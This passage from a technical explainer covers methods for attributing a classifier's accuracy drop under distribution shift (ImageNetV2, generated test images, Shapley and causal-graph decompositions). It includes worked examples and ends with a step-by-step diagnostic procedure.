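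To keep the rest of the picture closer to ImageNet, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion. For each class, they searched for a new "word", a list of numbers, that made the generator produce images like ImageNet's training images. They could then use the new word for "plate" in any request. With it, accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates and 75% on plates in the grass, so the grass lowered accuracy by 15 points. Accuracy on empty plates was 6%, which means the missing food had caused most of the failure that seemed to come from the grass.

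The unwanted change was easy to miss because every picture from the first request contained a plate and grass, as asked. The team found the same problem with real photographs, since a web search for plates with utensils also returned mostly empty plates. Any test set built from search phrases can contain an unrequested change without anyone noticing, including ImageNet-R, which used searches such as "lighthouse cartoon".

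Vendrow and colleagues released generated images for 23 kinds of change, including snow, night and studio lighting. Crowd workers found the intended object and change in these images more often than in Bing search results. Generators sometimes leave out the object or the change, so the team used CLIP to discard such images. As with LAION, this filtering favours images that CLIP recognises, and it may remove some valid images that are merely hard. Measured accuracy could then be too high, especially for models that resemble CLIP, and the drop in accuracy caused by snow or darkness could look smaller than it is.

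## Methods for dividing a drop between causes

In the earlier example of an object that is both rotated and resized, rotation lowered accuracy by 30 points or by 24, depending on which change was counted first. The same ambiguity affects any method that divides an accuracy drop between causes.

### The order of the changes

Suppose two test sets contain only easy and hard images:

| | Share of original set | Accuracy on original set | Share of new set | Accuracy on new set |
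|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 80% | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| Hard images | 20% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| All images | 100% | 82.0% | 100% | 70.4% |

Accuracy drops by 11.6 points because the new set has more hard images and because the classifier does worse within each difficulty group. One can separate the two causes by changing the mix of difficulty groups and the accuracy within them one at a time.

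If the mix changes first, overall accuracy falls to 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 50% = 74.0%. The mix then accounts for 8.0 points of the drop, and lower accuracy within the groups accounts for the other 3.6. If the accuracies within the groups change first, overall accuracy falls to 0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 44% = 79.2%. Lower accuracy within the groups then accounts for 2.8 points, and the mix for 8.8.

The results differ because the effect of the mix depends on the gap between the groups. Moving 20% of the images from easy to hard costs 20% of that gap, which is 40 points in the original set and 44 in the new one. In general, let w and w′ be a group's shares of the original and new sets, and a and a′ the accuracies on it. Summing over the groups gives

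mix first: drop = Σ (w − w′) × a + Σ w′ × (a − a′)

accuracy first: drop = Σ (w − w′) × a′ + Σ w × (a − a′)

In both formulas the left-hand sum is the effect of the mix. Both are exact, so the data cannot show which one is right.

A common compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players of a cooperative game. It averages each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. In the example, it attributes (8.0 + 8.8)/2 = 8.4 points to the mix and 3.2 to accuracy within the groups. This treats both causes alike, but splitting the ambiguous 0.8 points equally is a convention.

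The correction for ImageNetV2 changes accuracy first. Engstrom and colleagues took classifiers' accuracy on the new images at each selection frequency and weighted it by the original mix of frequencies, which corresponds to the 79.2% in the example. Their corrected drop of 3.6 points matches the mix-first figure above only by coincidence. This order shows how accurate classifiers would have been on new photographs with the intended mix, which is what a faithful copy of the test set should measure. Changing the mix first would instead show their accuracy on the original photographs with ImageNetV2's mix, and would leave a larger corrected drop if classifiers lose more accuracy on images with low selection frequencies than on the rest.

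### Comparing the sets on the inputs they share

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method that divides a drop in accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in the labels that go with the same inputs. The method works without groups, which matters because real photographs do not come in two groups.

As before, D and D′ are the original and new distributions. Let R be a model's error rate if labels go with inputs as they do in D, and R′ its error rate if they go together as in D′. The brackets after R and R′ show which inputs the average covers. Cai and colleagues also define a shared distribution M, which mostly contains inputs that are common in both sets. Then

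R′(D′) − R(D) = [R(M) − R(D)] + [R′(M) − R(M)] + [R′(D′) − R′(M)]

- *Harder familiar inputs, R(M) − R(D).* This term is large if the inputs that both sets share are harder than a typical original input.
- *Changed labels, R′(M) − R(M).* The inputs are the same on both sides, so only a change in how labels go with inputs can produce a difference.
- *Unfamiliar inputs, R′(D′) − R′(M).* This term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the new set but rare or absent in the original one.

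If p(x) and p′(x) describe how common an input x is in each set, the weight of x in M is proportional to p(x)p′(x)/(p(x) + p′(x)). In the two-group example, M is 72% easy and 28% hard. Harder familiar images account for 3.2 points of the drop, unfamiliar images for 5.3, and changed accuracy on the same kind of image for 3.1. The first two terms, which reflect the change in inputs, add up to 8.5 points, between the results of the two orders.

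Nobody knows p(x) for real data, so Cai and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the two sets apart. With equal numbers of inputs from each set, they weight each original input by the estimated probability that it came from the new set, and each new input by the estimated probability that it came from the original set. Inputs that the discriminator confidently assigns to the correct set therefore get little weight.

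The method requires some overlap between the inputs in the two test sets. If only the new set contains night photographs, there is no way to tell how the original procedure would have labeled them, so the entire accuracy loss on them goes into the unfamiliar-inputs term, whatever its cause. If the sets have no inputs in common, the decomposition is not valid.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had partly constructed. One model, trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Another was trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on people of all ages, and a third was trained on data that overrepresented young people. They also classified land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later.

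| Shift | Harder familiar inputs (points) | Changed labels (points) | Unfamiliar inputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without data on education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, training that hides the shift | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

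The census results fit the setup Cai and colleagues had created, in which they deliberately left education out of the West Virginia data. Marylanders are better educated on average, and education affects employment, so people who look alike in the remaining data are not equally likely to have a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

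The satellite results show how much the division of a drop between causes depends on how the inputs are described. Cai and colleagues compared images by the features in each network's next-to-last layer, because comparing raw pixels is impractical. One network had standard training, and the other used DANN, which trains a network to find features that do not reveal which set an image came from. Both networks lost about 7 points on the same images with the same labels. The loss appeared as a change in the inputs with standard training, but mostly as a change in the labels with DANN. DANN had made the features look alike in both sets, so any remaining difference had to appear in how labels go with features.

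A weak discriminator has the same effect. If it can only guess, all images get equal weight, the two input terms are zero, and the method attributes the whole drop to changed labels. The discriminators that Recht and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were right at most 53% of the time. With discriminators like these, the method would attribute most of the 8-point drop to changed labels, even though they had checked the hardest new images and found them valid.

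### Shares for the parts of a causal graph

Dividing a drop between only two kinds of change is often too coarse to be useful. A hospital may want to know whether a model does worse because its patients are older, because they have different vital signs at the same age, or because doctors treat them differently. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide a drop into one part for each variable's mechanism in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes.

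The mechanisms are the players in Shapley's game. For any set C of mechanisms, Val(C) is the change in performance if only the mechanisms in C take their new form and the rest stay as they were. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism d is

share of d = (1/n) × Σ [Val(C and d) − Val(C)] / (number of sets as large as C)

The sum covers every set C of the other n − 1 mechanisms, and the divisor is the number of those sets that are the same size as C. In the two-group example, n is 2 and the mix's share is ½ × 8.0 + ½ × (11.6 − 2.8) = 8.4 points.

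The shares always add up to the whole change in performance, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero. No data exist in which only some of the mechanisms have changed, so Zhang, Singh and colleagues estimate performance for each set of changed mechanisms by reweighting the original data. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 possible sets and over 3.6 million possible orders, so the team uses approximations for large graphs.

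In the researchers' main example, a model predicts whether patients in intensive care will die. They trained it on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on only 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). The score got worse by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to differences in the patients' ages. The researchers had created this age difference by removing some older patients from the Midwestern data, so the method identified a real cause, but nobody knows its correct share.

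They also applied the method to the cancer detection data on which the linear trend failed, which consists of tissue images from five hospitals. Most of the accuracy loss between hospitals came from differences in the images, and little came from differences in the labels. This fits the earlier explanation that the hospitals differ mainly in staining and imaging.

The causal graph has to come from outside knowledge, because observational data generally cannot determine the direction of causation. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show why the direction matters with two invented processes. In one, x causes y and the average of x changes. In the other, y causes x and the average of y changes. The error of a simple model that predicts y from x increases by exactly the same amount in both cases, but the increase should be attributed to x in the first and to y in the second.

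In the causal graph for the tissue samples, the arrow runs from image to label, because pathologists label what they see. The direction is less clear for ImageNet, because its builders searched for images by class name, and people then looked at the images and voted on the labels. A graph for ImageNetV2 would need to show the search and the vote separately, and the matching bias arose between those two steps.

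Later methods relax some of these requirements. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) requires users only to sort the variables into baseline variables, such as age, and variables that may depend on them. It divides the change in performance into three parts, due to changes in the baseline variables, in the other variables given the baseline, and in the outcome given both. It then calculates Shapley values for individual variables within the last two parts.

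*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a test for whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost an unacceptable amount of accuracy to changes in the inputs or the outcomes. The average drop can hide such subgroups.

*ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions rather than in its accuracy, and measures how complete its explanation is. It describes a trade-off among the earlier methods, where some rely on assumptions about causes or the type of shift and others give only a coarse division.

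### Which kind of change dominates in tables of data

The shared-distribution method also makes it possible to compare many drops. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied it to tabular data, in which each row describes a person, a taxi ride or a traffic accident. They trained models in one place or year and tested them in another. In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed labels accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for the share of pairs in which changed labels were the main cause.)

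The next table shows seven examples. R² describes the fit of the linear trend across many models.

| Task | Trained on → tested on | Drop (points) | Due to changed labels | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Length of taxi rides | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
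| Severity of accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The two shifts with the smallest share of changed labels have the best linear fits, though the researchers created the age shift artificially. Among the other five shifts, the share is a poor predictor of how good the fit is.

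Liu and colleagues attribute the "changed labels" in these data to missing variables; wrongly recorded answers are rarely the cause. For the income task, they looked for the people for whom the relationship between the recorded variables and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico, and found college graduates in fields such as management, finance and education. Because such jobs require communication, they suspected that language mattered. They added each person's English proficiency from the census records, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable did not significantly improve the California model's results in South Dakota, where changed labels had also caused most of a 9.9-point drop.

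For images, Liu and colleagues expect the same photograph to get the same label anywhere, unless the labels are very noisy. A photograph usually contains most of the information needed to name its object, and people assign the label by looking at it. The close linear fit on ImageNetV2 is consistent with this expectation, though it does not rule out faulty labels.

Their argument is also weaker for ImageNet than for an ideal image collection. If a photograph shows several classes, its official label depends on the search term used to find it, and the classifier isn't given that term. The search term is then a missing variable, much like proficiency in English. Any change in crowd workers' standards between 2010 and 2018 would also have changed the label rule.

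### Describing the difference in words

All these methods need a list of variables or features to compare, and nobody has a complete list for photographs. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) presents VisDiff, a program that compares two sets of images and produces short descriptions that fit more images in one set than in the other. The paper applies VisDiff to ImageNet and ImageNetV2, both as whole collections and class by class, and cites the later dates of some ImageNetV2 photographs as a known difference between the two.

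A description of this kind is a hypothesis about the cause of a drop. The share of the drop it explains can be calculated in the same way as for unusual poses in ImageNet-X, from how often the description fits images in each set and how much accuracy the classifier loses on those images. Even a striking difference between the sets explains none of the drop if the classifier loses no accuracy on the images that fit the description.

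Descriptions of single classes also need a check against chance, because ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class. If a feature appears in 10% of the pictures of every class in both distributions, about 70 of the 1,000 classes will have it in at least three of their ten new pictures by chance. A program that searches for differences will tend to find these classes. Fresh images from the same class would show whether the difference is real, but for ImageNetV2 they would have to come from its remaining Flickr candidates.

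### Why shares can mislead

The share assigned to each cause depends on which variables someone measured. In the two-group example, accuracy on hard images fell from 50% to 44%, as if the classifier had become worse at them. Suppose the hard images consist of small objects and half-hidden objects, and the classifier's accuracy is 60% on small objects and 40% on half-hidden ones in both test sets. If small objects make up half of the hard images in the original set but only 20% in the new one, accuracy on hard images still falls from 50% to 44%. With three groups instead of two, only the 2-point loss on easy images counts as lower accuracy within groups. That term shrinks from between 2.8 and 3.6 points to between 1.2 and 1.6, although the images and the classifier are the same.

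The corrected drop on ImageNetV2 also depends on which properties of the images are measured. Cai and colleagues note that their method works with any summary of the data, including metadata, in place of the full input. Selection frequency is one such summary, and the corrected drop is the part of the drop it does not account for. Measuring more properties could shrink the corrected drop further without any change in the classifiers.

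Noise in the measurements also moves points from one cause to another. Suppose the new set again has 40% hard images instead of 20%, but accuracy is 90% on easy images and 50% on hard ones in both sets. The drop is 8 points, and the mix causes all of it. Now suppose that the people who sort the images put 20% of each group in the wrong one. The figures they would see are:

| Images sorted as | Share of original set | Accuracy on original set | Share of new set | Accuracy on new set |
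|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68% | 87.6% | 56% | 84.3% |
| Hard | 32% | 70.0% | 44% | 60.9% |

Accuracy seems to have fallen in both groups. The change in mix appears to account for only 2.1 or 2.8 of the 8 points lost, depending on the order of the calculation, and the rest looks like a failure of the classifier. As with the crowd votes on ImageNetV2, correcting this takes more measurements per image rather than more images.

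A hidden variable can look like a change in the label rule, as education did in Maryland and English in Puerto Rico. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a system that records user activity. If users become more active because more of them are young, their recorded ages explain the change. If activity changes while the recorded demographics stay the same, an unrecorded factor is probably responsible, and the link between demographics and activity seems to have changed.

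A real change in the population can also look like a fault in data preparation, because both can alter the same features. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing attribution methods do not explicitly distinguish the two, so it tests them together. ImageNetV2 has the same problem, since a lower selection frequency could come from a change in what people photograph or from how the team matched the images. Engstrom and colleagues could identify the matching as a cause only because they also varied the number of votes and filtered the pool of candidates.

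For medical images, *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates how a model's performance would change if the annotation rules differed between two hospitals but the scanners did not. This is similar to separating label problems from image problems on ImageNetV2. But the estimate comes from reweighting existing images, so its accuracy depends on the causal graph and the records it uses.

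Even when a cause's share of the loss is correct, fixing that cause may reduce the loss by a different amount. In the intensive care example, age accounted for 29.5% of the loss, but when Zhang, Singh and colleagues added more older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the loss shrank by 36.6%. The figures can differ because the share describes a fixed model on different patients, while retraining produces a new model whose predictions may change for every patient.

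When properties are correlated, part of the drop can be attributed to the wrong one. If dark photographs are also blurry, darkness may be assigned a large share of the drop even though brightening the photographs would not improve accuracy. Shares can also exceed 100%. If harder images lower accuracy by 5 points and cleaner labels raise it by 2, the drop is 3 points and the harder images account for 167% of it. Contributions are therefore easier to interpret in points than as percentages of the drop.

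### A procedure for an unexplained drop

Someone whose model does worse on new test images could proceed as follows.

1. *Check the measurement.* Run the same code on both sets and calculate the standard error of the drop. With 2,000 images in each set and accuracy near 80%, the 95% interval is about 2.5 points either way. Look for copies of the original test images in the training data.
2. *Relabel a sample of both sets together.* Mix the images, hide which set each came from, and have the same people list every valid class. Scoring the model against the new labels shows how much of the drop depends on the old ones.
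3. *Test other viewers.* Include people and models that did not learn from the original collection. If a model trained elsewhere loses about as much, the new images are probably harder. If it loses much less, they are probably just unfamiliar to the original model. With enough new images, retraining gives a more direct answer.
4. *Write down how each set was made and measure what could differ.* Take the measurements afresh on both sets at the same time. Do not reuse any measurement that helped to select the images.
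5. *Divide the drop in both orders and report both results.* Check that each kind of image occurs in both sets. Then repeat the calculation with fewer measurements per image. If the unexplained part grows, noise is probably still inflating it in the full calculation.
6. *Change the leading suspect by itself.* If framing seems to cost 5 points, crop the images in both sets and see whether the drop shrinks by about that much. If the selection of images seems responsible, select a new sample by a better rule from the same candidates.
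7. *Report the remainder as unexplained.* Give its interval, and name a cause only if a separate experiment supports it.
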